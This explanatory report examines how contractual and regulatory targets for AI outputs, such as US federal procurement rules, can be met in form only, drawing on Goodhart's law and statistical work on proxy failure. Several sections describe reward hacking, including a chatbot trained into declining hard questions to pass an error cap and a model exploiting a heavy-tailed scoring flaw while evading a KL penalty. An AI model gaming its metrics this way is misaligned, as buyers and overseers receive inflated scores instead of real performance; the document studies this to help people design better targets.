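# How contractual targets for AI behaviour can be met in form only

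## What a behavioural target is and what Goodhart's law says

A behavioural target is a measurable goal for an AI system's outputs, set in a contract, legal settlement or regulation, with consequences for missing it. Buyers and regulators like these targets because they can rarely monitor everything a system does, and a single figure is easy to check and enforce. But a system can reach the figure while the behaviour that prompted the target continues much as before.

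In an invented example, a retailer buys a customer-support chatbot under a contract that caps wrong answers at 2% of a test set of 1,000 customer questions. The vendor runs the test every quarter and loses a tenth of its fee if the result is above the cap. At first the chatbot answers every question and gets 8 of the 800 easy ones and 60 of the 200 hard ones wrong, an error rate of 6.8%. The vendor then adjusts it to decline 180 of the hard questions with an apology. Wrong answers drop to 14, or 1.4%, so the vendor keeps its full fee, but correct answers fall from 932 to 806.

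The property is what the retailer wanted, which was solved customer problems. The metric, or proxy, is the quantity that stands in for the property, in this case the share of test questions with a wrong answer. The threshold is 2%, and the consequence is the loss of a tenth of the fee. The vendor is both the contractor, which has to meet the target, and the measurer, which computes the metric. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare this dual role to companies "grading their own homework" and note its patchy record in other industries. Compliance in form occurs when a contractor meets the metric but the property does not improve, or improves much less than the metric suggests.

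Whether the chatbot's apologies amount to that depends on the property the target was meant to secure. About 54 customers who would have received a wrong answer now receive no answer, and a retailer worried only about false statements on refunds could fairly call this a success. If the contract gives the 2% figure but not its purpose, the two sides have no basis for settling the argument.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

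The usual name for the problem comes from central banking. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, worked with A. D. Crockett on whether the money supply predicted changes in output and prices. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), their first results suggested quite a stable relationship. In 1971 the British authorities changed their approach to managing money. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

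In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog, Goodhart recalls that central banks in several countries wanted to control inflation and needed a more immediate target. Each chose the measure of money that had until then had the most stable relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart accepted that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have weakened them anyway, but he noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

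In the same account, Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him saying much the same in an interview. The original evidence was only some money statistics from one turbulent period, with no comparison to countries without such targets, but the law has lasted because its mechanism is easy to believe.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates that mechanism with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, since couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The regularity held only while nobody had a reason to work around it. The Lucas critique in economics is closely related. Robert Lucas argued that relationships observed under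 one policy cannot predict the results of another if the policy itself shaped them. Steele finds Lucas less pessimistic than Goodhart, because Lucas allowed that forecasters could include people's likely reactions in their analysis.

Goodhart also made the less often quoted point that the authorities who set a target want to report success too, and may ignore the regulated party's manipulation of the result when they notice it. A procurement officer who proposed the 2% cap may be as reluctant as the vendor to learn that the cap means little.

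Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, proposed a more pessimistic version of Goodhart's law in the mid-1970s. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for making decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of his examples are good. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had very few. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while census figures had decided almost nothing until recently.

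Another of his cases is close to a behavioural target in the modern sense. Schools in Texarkana hired outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and tied the contractors' pay to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to particular items from the final test. They argued that they had met the agreed goal, which was a higher score on that test.

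The most quoted wording of Goodhart's law is now the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the spread of audit through British universities, and the line reworks one from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), that every measure which becomes a target "becomes a bad measure". In her next sentence, which Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reproduces, Strathern claims more narrowly that the more people come to expect a good examination result, the less the result helps to tell candidates apart. That could happen even if every candidate had learned more. By the same reasoning, an error rate doesn't help a retailer choose among five vendors if all five report 1.4%.

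People treat the three statements as interchangeable, which does no harm for many purposes, but they are about different things. Goodhart's is about the link between two quantities, which can fail even while both figures remain accurate. In the example, the vendor's count of wrong answers is exact but no longer tracks solved problems. Strathern's is about the worth of the measure itself. Campbell also predicted damage to the activity being measured, which in the example is the loss of 126 correct answers. In *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, alexwlchan draws a similar line between the value of a measure and the social pressure and corruption it causes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into several distinct kinds. They consider that Campbell arguably came first and that writers have used Goodhart's name so broadly that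 its meaning is perhaps ambiguous. The three statements share the idea that a measure tends to lose its link to what it measured once somebody uses it as a target.

### Four histories behind one number

The retailer might know only that the reported error rate has fallen from 6.8% to 1.4%. The vendor may have connected the chatbot to the order database, so that it now gets the hard questions right, which would be a real improvement.

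Or the test set may have been poor from the start. If most of its questions concern opening hours and postage, a vendor can honestly improve those answers and report a true figure that never had much to do with solved problems. In that case, the parties chose a bad metric and nobody manipulated it.

Gaming is effort that raises the metric without improving the property, and the 180 apologies are an example. Every line of the test log is true, and the vendor has broken no term of the contract. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* describes gaming in hospitals, drawing on research by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood. To meet a four-hour target for emergency patients, hospital trusts called in extra staff and cancelled operations elsewhere during the measurement period. They kept patients queuing in ambulances until managers were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission. They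 also put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, which comes close to the last possibility, falsifying data. The chatbot's vendor would have falsified data if it had marked 54 wrong answers as right.

The line between gaming and falsification is not always clear. Campbell cited research on police departments whose superiors judged them by the proportion of crimes solved. Some officers waited to record a complaint until they had solved it. Each record was true, but the records as a whole were misleading, and there was no independent list of complaints to check them against.

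Some writers also reject the distinction between gaming and bad measurement. Dan Davies's newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that complaints about "teaching to the test" really mean that the examiners are not testing the right thing. This is partly right, since a perfect measure of the property would leave nothing to game. But Campbell had a reasonable answer, which was that achievement tests might well be good indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but lost their value when the scores became the goal. The same test can therefore be adequate one year and poor the next. This is a problem for buyers, because a pilot study showing that the error rate tracks customer satisfaction describes a period when nobody's fee depended on the error rate.

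The retailer cannot tell from the 1.4% alone which of these histories occurred. It would need other information, such as how many questions the chatbot declined, how many customers rang back about the same problem, or the raw transcripts. What the retailer should do next also depends on which one occurred. If the metric was bad, it needs a new one. If the results were falsified, it has a grievance under almost any contract, but a vendor that gamed the metric may have done everything it promised.

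### How training can game a metric unaided

People often game a target deliberately. It can also be gamed without anyone planning it, because of how developers build and adjust language models, the kind of AI system behind most current chatbots.

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuations slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use for answering a customer's question about a missing parcel. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as customer questions paired with good replies.

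Both stages of training offer ways to change a metric. If the training text includes the test questions and answers, the chatbot may reproduce those answers without getting better at new questions. If the fine-tuning examples show staff politely declining anything difficult, the chatbot will learn to do the same.

In reinforcement learning, a scorer gives each of the model's answers a number, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a person, a second model trained on people's judgements, or an automatic check. Suppose the vendor wants to discourage mistakes, so it gives one point for a correct answer, takes away four for a wrong one, and gives zero for declining. On an easy question the chatbot is right 99% of the time, so answering scores 0.99 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.95 points on average. On a hard question it is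 right 70% of the time, so answering scores 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 on average. Answering scores better than declining only when the chance of being right is above 80%, so training will tend to produce a chatbot that declines the hard questions.

No engineer had to choose that policy, and possibly nobody noticed it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well on its training or test signal by means its designers did not intend. How much a system does this depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a person, a firm or a training process searches for ways to raise the metric. A training run can try far more variations than a vendor's staff could, without distinguishing the ones the retailer would object to.

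The contractor can also change the chatbot's behaviour without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually out of the customer's sight. Adding one line that tells the chatbot to apologise whenever it is unsure might be enough to get under the cap. An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the customer sees it and blocks or replaces some of them. Many vendors license their model from another company and have little or no say over pre-training, so prompts and filters are the easiest tools for them to use. Both are also easy to change and to reverse.

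All of these are also ordinary ways to improve a chatbot, so finding one in use doesn't prove that a target was met in form only. A system prompt that sends doubtful refund questions to a human colleague lowers the count of wrong answers, and if the colleague resolves the refund, the customer gets the service the retailer was paying for.

### Where the law stops

Goodhart's Sydney wording was that a regularity "will tend to" collapse. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* quotes a version in which it "will collapse", and Strathern's sentence has no hedge either. The cautious wording is better. Davies's essay maintains that Strathern's version "can't be right" as it stands. Goodhart was evidently not against targets as such, since, as the essay points out, he was an international adviser on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which it calls the birth of modern inflation targeting.

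According to the essay, this is because the law applies to proxies. A vaccination programme that aims to reduce smallpox cases does not make the number of cases a bad measure of smallpox. Someone who targets the outcome they care about may still have trouble counting it, but there is no statistical link between a proxy and the outcome to break. If that is right, the safest behavioural targets use metrics as close as possible to the property they are meant to measure, and the retailer should have counted solved problems.

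The essay presents an argument rather than results, and a reader replying beneath it identifies a weakness. Smallpox counts include only detected or reported cases, and an official can lower them by testing less or by frightening the people who report. Nearly everything a contract could specify about an AI system is indirect in this way. Even a "solved problem" is in practice a closed ticket or a customer who did not ring back. The reader suggests favouring measures that are hard to influence except by the intended route when trust is low, and notes the obvious problems that would follow if a central bank with an inflation target also compiled the inflation statistics. The vendor in the example is in a similar position because it runs its own test.

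## How targets for model outputs are written into contracts

The retailer's 2% cap had a metric, a threshold, someone to measure it and a consequence for exceeding it. Real purchasing rules for AI systems run to many pages and often leave out at least one of these four elements. US federal purchasing is a well-documented example, because agencies publish their rules and sometimes several drafts of them. Since December 2025, agencies have had to include terms in their new contracts on the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models.

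### Two principles and four documents

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the large language models (LLMs) that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025; official number M-26-04) turned the order into purchasing instructions. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

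It contains two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs, unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily see them. The order, as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), gives one example of a dogma, "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Vought's version omits the example.

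Both principles describe properties a model should have, but neither includes a metric. The neutrality principle also covers both the model's outputs and the developer's intentions. Anyone with access to a model can sample its answers and look for a political lean, but the answers can't show what the developer's staff intended. A model that leans to one side only because of its training text might break the rule on outputs without breaking the rule on developers.

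For every LLM purchase, agencies must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Most established vendors will already have the first three. Vought accepts "a general inbox" for the last. A vendor can therefore supply the whole minimum package without running any new tests on its model.

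Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, so vendors can respond with generic answers. Her example is xAI. In its card for Grok 4, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what it had done about it, and its later card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Hickok is an interested critic, because her own organisation had urged OMB to require independent evaluation of vendors' claims, but anyone can check her claim about the Grok 4.1 card against the card itself.

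She also complains that reports of bad outputs usually go to the vendor, which then decides whether to act. That is a fair description of the vendor's reporting channel, but Vought separately tells agencies to set up processes for their own staff to report violations, and an agency could use those to keep its own count.

### Optional tests and material terms

An agency that wants more assurance may ask for the items on Vought's longer list, which include the system prompt, the types of output that filters restrict, and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. The list also includes the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics".

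A prompt pair is two requests that differ only in their political side, such as "Make the best case for a tax cut" and "Make the best case against a tax cut". A tester sends both to the model and compares the answers. To score the comparison, somebody has to choose the topics, decide what counts as unequal treatment, which might be a refusal, a shorter answer or an extra warning, and decide how many unequal pairs out of, say, 500 are too many. M-26-04 doesn't specify any of this, so the agency receives results for whatever the vendor chose to measure.

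A material term is one important enough that breaking it can justify withholding payment or ending the contract. Vought advises agencies to label the relevant requirements, which he identifies as the two lists of information, as material to eligibility and payment. An agency could then terminate the contract if the vendor refused to correct an identified case of noncompliance. On that reading, payment depends on supplying this information, and a slanted answer matters only after somebody has identified it and the vendor has declined to act. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly describes the guidance as "relatively limited" because it bars no particular model and only makes vendors provide information.

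Agencies must modify existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", but they must do so before extending them. Hickok calls this "a massive loophole", because most of the large developers already had federal contracts. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 at $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI's $1 contract ran until August 2026. At these prices, financial penalties tied to payment give developers little reason to change a model. Losing the federal government as a customer would be a more serious threat. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

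### What two departments added

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers that took effect on 8 May, comes closer to setting a behavioural target. Solicitations should include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" and a mandatory plan for bias testing. Systems must undergo validation tests for accuracy and bias before operational use, and vendors must support independent testing, including prompt-pair analysis. The department treats the requirements as material to payment, and a vendor that breaks them may lose the contract.

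The guidance leaves the figures to each solicitation. This is reasonable in principle, because a tool that summarises safety reports needs a stricter limit than one that drafts invitations. But it leaves a lot for a contracting officer to work out. The letter's list of definitions includes bias but not accuracy, and the guidance does not identify the independent testers. The guidance also excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

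The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026, with separate templates for choosing which documents to demand, for solicitations and for the contract itself. Harper reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory but that Pentagon offices may tailor the language to the risk of each purchase. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation. The department can then act if the contractor does not take the required corrective action.

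This procedure applies to individual outputs, not error rates, so a model that gives one slanted answer in a million conversations could prompt the same notice as a model that gives one in ten. A contractor can also meet the 15-day deadline by sending a letter, whatever happens to the model afterwards. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, warned in November that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors.

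### The GSA clause from March to October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many other agencies buy goods and services, so its standard terms apply far beyond its own offices. On 6 March 2026 it circulated a draft of a new clause, 552.239-7001, titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). The draft included both principles and restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Even this first version required the contractor only to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its system followed the principles, not to guarantee that it would.

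The government's powers in the draft were more definite. It could run automated assessments at any time, using its own benchmarks, on the version of the system its own users had. The contractor had to build the interfaces for these tests, but the government did not have to disclose the test data or methods, and it "may" share the results. It could suspend use of the system until the contractor fixed any performance problems. If an agency terminated the contract because the contractor had failed to comply with the principles, the contractor would owe reasonable decommissioning costs, with no upper limit. A contractor could therefore have lost its business because of its score on a test that it had never seen and that had no stated pass mark.

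One demand in the March draft implied a threshold. The system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's own discretionary policies, which amounts to a cap of zero on one kind of refusal. Counting refusals would be easier than telling whether each came from a policy, a technical limit or a misunderstanding. MeriTalk reported that civil liberties advocates argued the draft's requirements could weaken safety safeguards in commercial systems.

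The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) also warned, on behalf of vendors, that unnecessarily burdensome requirements could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. GSA had allowed two weeks for comments. FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* describes how companies and lawyers scrambled before the agency extended the deadline to 3 April.

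GSA published a second draft on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). This version protected contractors better. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* lists a cap on decommissioning liability and a requirement that the government give written notice and a chance to fix problems before it terminates for cause. But the neutrality terms became more specific. They prohibited contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning, reference documents, system prompts or other configuration, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Engineers can see from this list which methods to avoid, but applying it still depends on a shared idea of what a partisan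 answer is.

Large vendors and civil-society groups then objected to the same terms. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major issues with the "unbiased AI principles", among other provisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), writing with the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn, urged GSA to remove the principles as "ill-defined". EPIC (2026) also credited GSA with substantial improvements, including the removal of a provision that would have required systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, was more concerned with practicalities and asked for a phased timetable and for relief from obligations that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone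 can download, could not realistically meet (PSC, 2026).

GSA issued the final wording on 28 September, effective from 19 October. The clause is a class deviation, a departure from the agency's normal regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. It applies when the government is buying a system in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The central sentence, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, requires a contractor to make "reasonable efforts", in designing, training and configuring the model, to have it "respond" when users ask for facts or analysis and give priority to accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements.

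The March draft required the system to be "truthful in responding" to factual questions. The final sentence requires reasonable efforts to make the model "respond", and omits the word "truthful". It adds that uncertainty "must" be acknowledged, but the grammar leaves unclear whether the model or the contractor has this duty, and whether reasonable efforts are enough to meet it. A contractor whose model gives many wrong answers could still comply by showing that it tried reasonably hard, while one that made no effort would be in breach even if its model were accurate.

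The government kept its right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and other factors it chooses. It can now suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had resolved the problems. After a termination for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. That would be at most $500,000 on a $2 million order and about ten cents on an order at xAI's price of $0.42.

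FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports reactions to the revised clause. Jessica Tillipman, who works on procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" and thought they reflected how unworkable the neutrality requirement had been, "both technically and contractually". But contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though the clause no longer lists those principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still read the accuracy wording broadly to advance a political agenda, though with less room than before.

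This last worry arises because the clause gives the contractor a vague duty but lets the government choose the test and stop using the model whatever the result. A cautious vendor therefore has a reason to find out what the officials in charge want to hear, even though the rule is about neutrality.

### Deadlines that measure notices

Most of the numbers in the final clause set deadlines for communication. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model, and five business days to pass on news that a provider is retiring a model. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of having actual knowledge of it. FedScoop also reports a seven-day limit for disclosing a change that materially increases bias or makes outputs less truthful.

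A contractor can meet all of these deadlines by sending emails. The seven-day rule is closest to the model's behaviour, but it depends on someone having measured bias before and after the change. Without an agreed metric, two honest engineers could disagree about whether an increase was material. The 72-hour rule gives contractors some incentive not to look for violations, because a contractor that never looks will seldom have actual knowledge of them. The government could offset this by running its own tests regularly.

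The clause's oversight provision is similar. When a system works through intermediate steps, such as searching documents before it answers, it must provide a summary of the steps it records. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that this covers the recorded steps and not the model's internal reasoning. The summary can help an auditor trace a wrong answer to a bad document, but a contractor can provide a complete one even if the model is often wrong.

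These terms may still change. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of standing contracts on 6 November 2026, with a formal rulemaking to follow.

### Advertised accuracy and accuracy warranties

Vendors often advertise a performance figure before it appears in a contract. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Paxton's office concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement included no fine.

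A rate that low is very hard to check. If the rate is per summary and errors occur independently, a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would give a (1 − 0.00001)^*n* chance of finding no severe error in *n* summaries. This chance falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 300,000. A hospital's clinicians would therefore need to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors before the hospital could accept the advertised rate with 95% confidence.

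The settlement set no rate for the software to meet. If Pieces uses such figures in its marketing, it must either disclose what each metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings. If Pieces measured a rate of 1 in 1,000 and advertised it with a clear definition, it would satisfy the disclosure requirement, although a hospital might well decide not to buy.

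In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, took a similar approach with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission alleged that testing had shown the detector to be only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Its order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well the product works, but again sets no minimum accuracy.

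An accuracy warranty goes further, because the seller promises in the contract that the product will perform to a stated level. If it falls short, the buyer can usually claim a remedy such as a repair, a refund or damages. A warranty that a chatbot will answer at least 95% of a specified test set correctly is a behavioural target in the full sense. Most private contracts are confidential, so it is hard to know how common these warranties are. Some vendors instead tie the price to performance, charging for each problem their system resolves.

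Sellers can also disclaim accuracy in their standard terms. GSA's clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, so a disclaimer could not cancel the duty of reasonable effort. But a buyer who wants to enforce a particular error rate would still have to write that rate into the order.

### Which parts each instrument leaves open

The table separates M-26-04 and the GSA clause into two rows each, because their parts work differently.

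| Instrument | Metric | Threshold | Measurer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04: minimum documents | Presence of four items | All four | Buying agency | Possible termination if the vendor refuses to correct a failing |
| M-26-04: optional bias tests | Vendor's choice | None | Vendor | Possible termination if the agency makes the request material and the vendor refuses to correct a failing |
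| Energy Department letter | Accuracy and bias, with details left to the solicitation | Left to the solicitation | Independent testers, not identified | Loss of payment or termination |
| Pentagon templates | Individual disputed outputs | None | Pentagon officials | Response due in 15 business days, then possible action |
| GSA clause: duty of effort | Contractor's effort | "Reasonable" | Ordering agency | Possible termination, with decommissioning costs up to 25% of the order |
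| GSA clause: automated assessments | Bias, truthfulness, safety and factors the government chooses | None stated | Government | Suspension at any time |
| Pieces settlement | Any accuracy figure the company advertises | None | Pieces or an auditor | State enforcement |

The threshold is the part most often missing. Only the minimum documents have a threshold that both sides could apply without dispute, and that threshold concerns paperwork. The Energy Department tells its officers to set thresholds for accuracy, so its individual contracts may contain real behavioural targets even though the letter does not.

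The metric is least fixed in GSA's automated assessments, where the government can add factors as it likes. The vendor has the same freedom in M-26-04's bias tests. In both cases, the other party cannot predict or contest the score with much confidence.

Contracts state the consequences much more clearly, probably because procurement lawyers have long experience with termination, suspension and liability caps and very little with measuring political slant. The US Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements was specific about the other parts too, setting percentages for how evenly the company had to deliver the ads and providing for an outside reviewer to check them.

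## Why a metric and the property it stands for come apart

Even if a contract specifies a metric, a threshold, who measures it and the consequence of missing it, the property the metric stands for may not improve. This is partly statistical. Even if everyone is honest, a buyer who picks the highest score also selects for any errors that raised it. Incentives explain the rest, because the contractor decides how to raise the metric and will usually look for a cheap way.

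### Four ways the link can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant start from a regulator who cannot observe the goal directly and so accepts only systems that score above some cut-off on a proxy. In a contract, the regulator is usually the buyer. They describe four mechanisms that can make the proxy diverge from the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Every score reflects both the property and some error, so the systems with the best scores tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose the retailer's vendor has ten versions of its chatbot, each with a true error rate of 2.5%, and tests each one on a fresh sample of 1,000 questions. Each version has about an 18% chance of scoring at or below the 2% cap. If the vendor may submit the best of the ten results, it has a better than 85% chance of passing, although every version's true error rate is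 above the cap. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the effects because it occurs with any inexact metric.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among chatbots that answer almost every question, fewer wrong answers probably go with more solved problems. But if the retailer tightened its cap from 2% to 0.01%, most of the chatbots that met it would answer hardly anything. This can happen because the buyer fitted too simple a rule to limited data, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal case as harder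 to anticipate.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a buyer sets a target for a metric that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose a hospital notices that its most accurate patient summaries quote the medical record more often, and writes a minimum of five quotations per summary into its contract. The accurate summaries had more quotations because they drew on a thorough reading of the record. Adding quotations to a careless summary doesn't make it thorough. The hospital's data were correct and the vendor did what the contract required, but once summaries included quotations just to meet the minimum, having more quotations no longer indicated that a summary was accurate.

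Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. The usual illustration is a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a retailer pays a vendor for each resolved problem, the vendor's chatbot might send out confusing delivery notices and then resolve the questions they provoke. The other party can also act before the buyer chooses. If an agency will buy whichever model has the best neutrality score, a vendor with several models has a reason to tune the most profitable one to the quirks of the test.

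These mechanisms often occur together. The 180 apologies that brought the retailer's chatbot under its cap are adversarial if one of the vendor's engineers thought of them, but look more like the extremal case if training produced them unaided. Identifying the mechanism still matters, because a larger test set would reduce the effect of luck on the scores but would do nothing about invented support tickets.

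### How much of a high score is real

The regressional case has simple arithmetic. Let *M* be the metric, *V* the true value of the property and *E* the error, so that *M* = *V* + *E*. Suppose that *V* and *E* are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0. For a system with a score of *m*,

expected *V* = *m* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*E*)),

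where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version.

If *V* and *E* each have a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), and a score of 3 implies an expected *V* of 1.5. If the standard deviation of *E* is 3, the fraction is 1/(1 + 9), and the same score implies an expected *V* of 0.3. On the noisier test, a system would need to score 15 for the buyer to expect a *V* of 1.5.

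So the buyer gets less than the score suggests, but a higher score still means a higher expected *V*. With this kind of noise, asking for a higher score is never harmful. This noise is also the easiest kind to correct. *Embedded Agency* recommends using Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying the score by the fraction above. A buyer can estimate part of the error by repeating the test with new questions and seeing how much the results vary. This shows the error that comes from the random choice of questions, but not the error from a lasting mismatch between the test questions and what customers ask.

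### Errors with heavy tails

This reassuring result depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors almost impossible. Suppose instead that a bug in the test adds 10 points to the score of one system in every 1,000, and the other scores are exact. *V* is still normal with a standard deviation of 1. A buyer who accepts every system scoring at least 2 gets an average *V* of about 2.3. Raising the pass mark to 3 lowers the average to 1.9, and raising it to 4 lowers it to 0.1. Systems with a *V* of at least 4 are much rarer than faulty scores, so nearly every system that passes at that mark does so because of the bug.

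An error has a heavy tail if the chance of it exceeding *x* falls more slowly, as *x* grows, than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a buyer keeps raising the pass mark on a metric with such an error, the average *V* of the systems that pass approaches the average of all systems, so extreme selection does nothing to raise *V*. The proof assumes that the error is independent of *V*, that its tail meets a condition slightly stricter than heaviness, and that the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter than the error's. If the error's tail is light enough and *V* has no upper limit, the average *V* of the systems that pass rises without limit.

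This happens because, when the sum of two quantities is extremely large and one of them has a heavy tail, the most likely explanation is a single extreme value of that quantity. In the bug example, the error cannot exceed 10, so a pass mark well above 10 would select for quality again. A heavy-tailed error has no such limit, and there is always a larger and rarer fault. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law when errors are normally distributed, but if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

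The same problem affects a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, to keep it where the reward is fairly accurate. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach any average reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

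Suppose a chatbot's answers normally score about 0, but one answer in a million scores 1,000 because of a flaw in the scoring. If the chatbot starts giving that answer once in every hundred replies, its average reward rises by 10. The KL divergence from its original behaviour is only about 0.08 nats, less than the 0.19 nats that would result from always choosing the better of two ordinary answers. The penalty is therefore small, and 99 replies in 100 look exactly as they did before.

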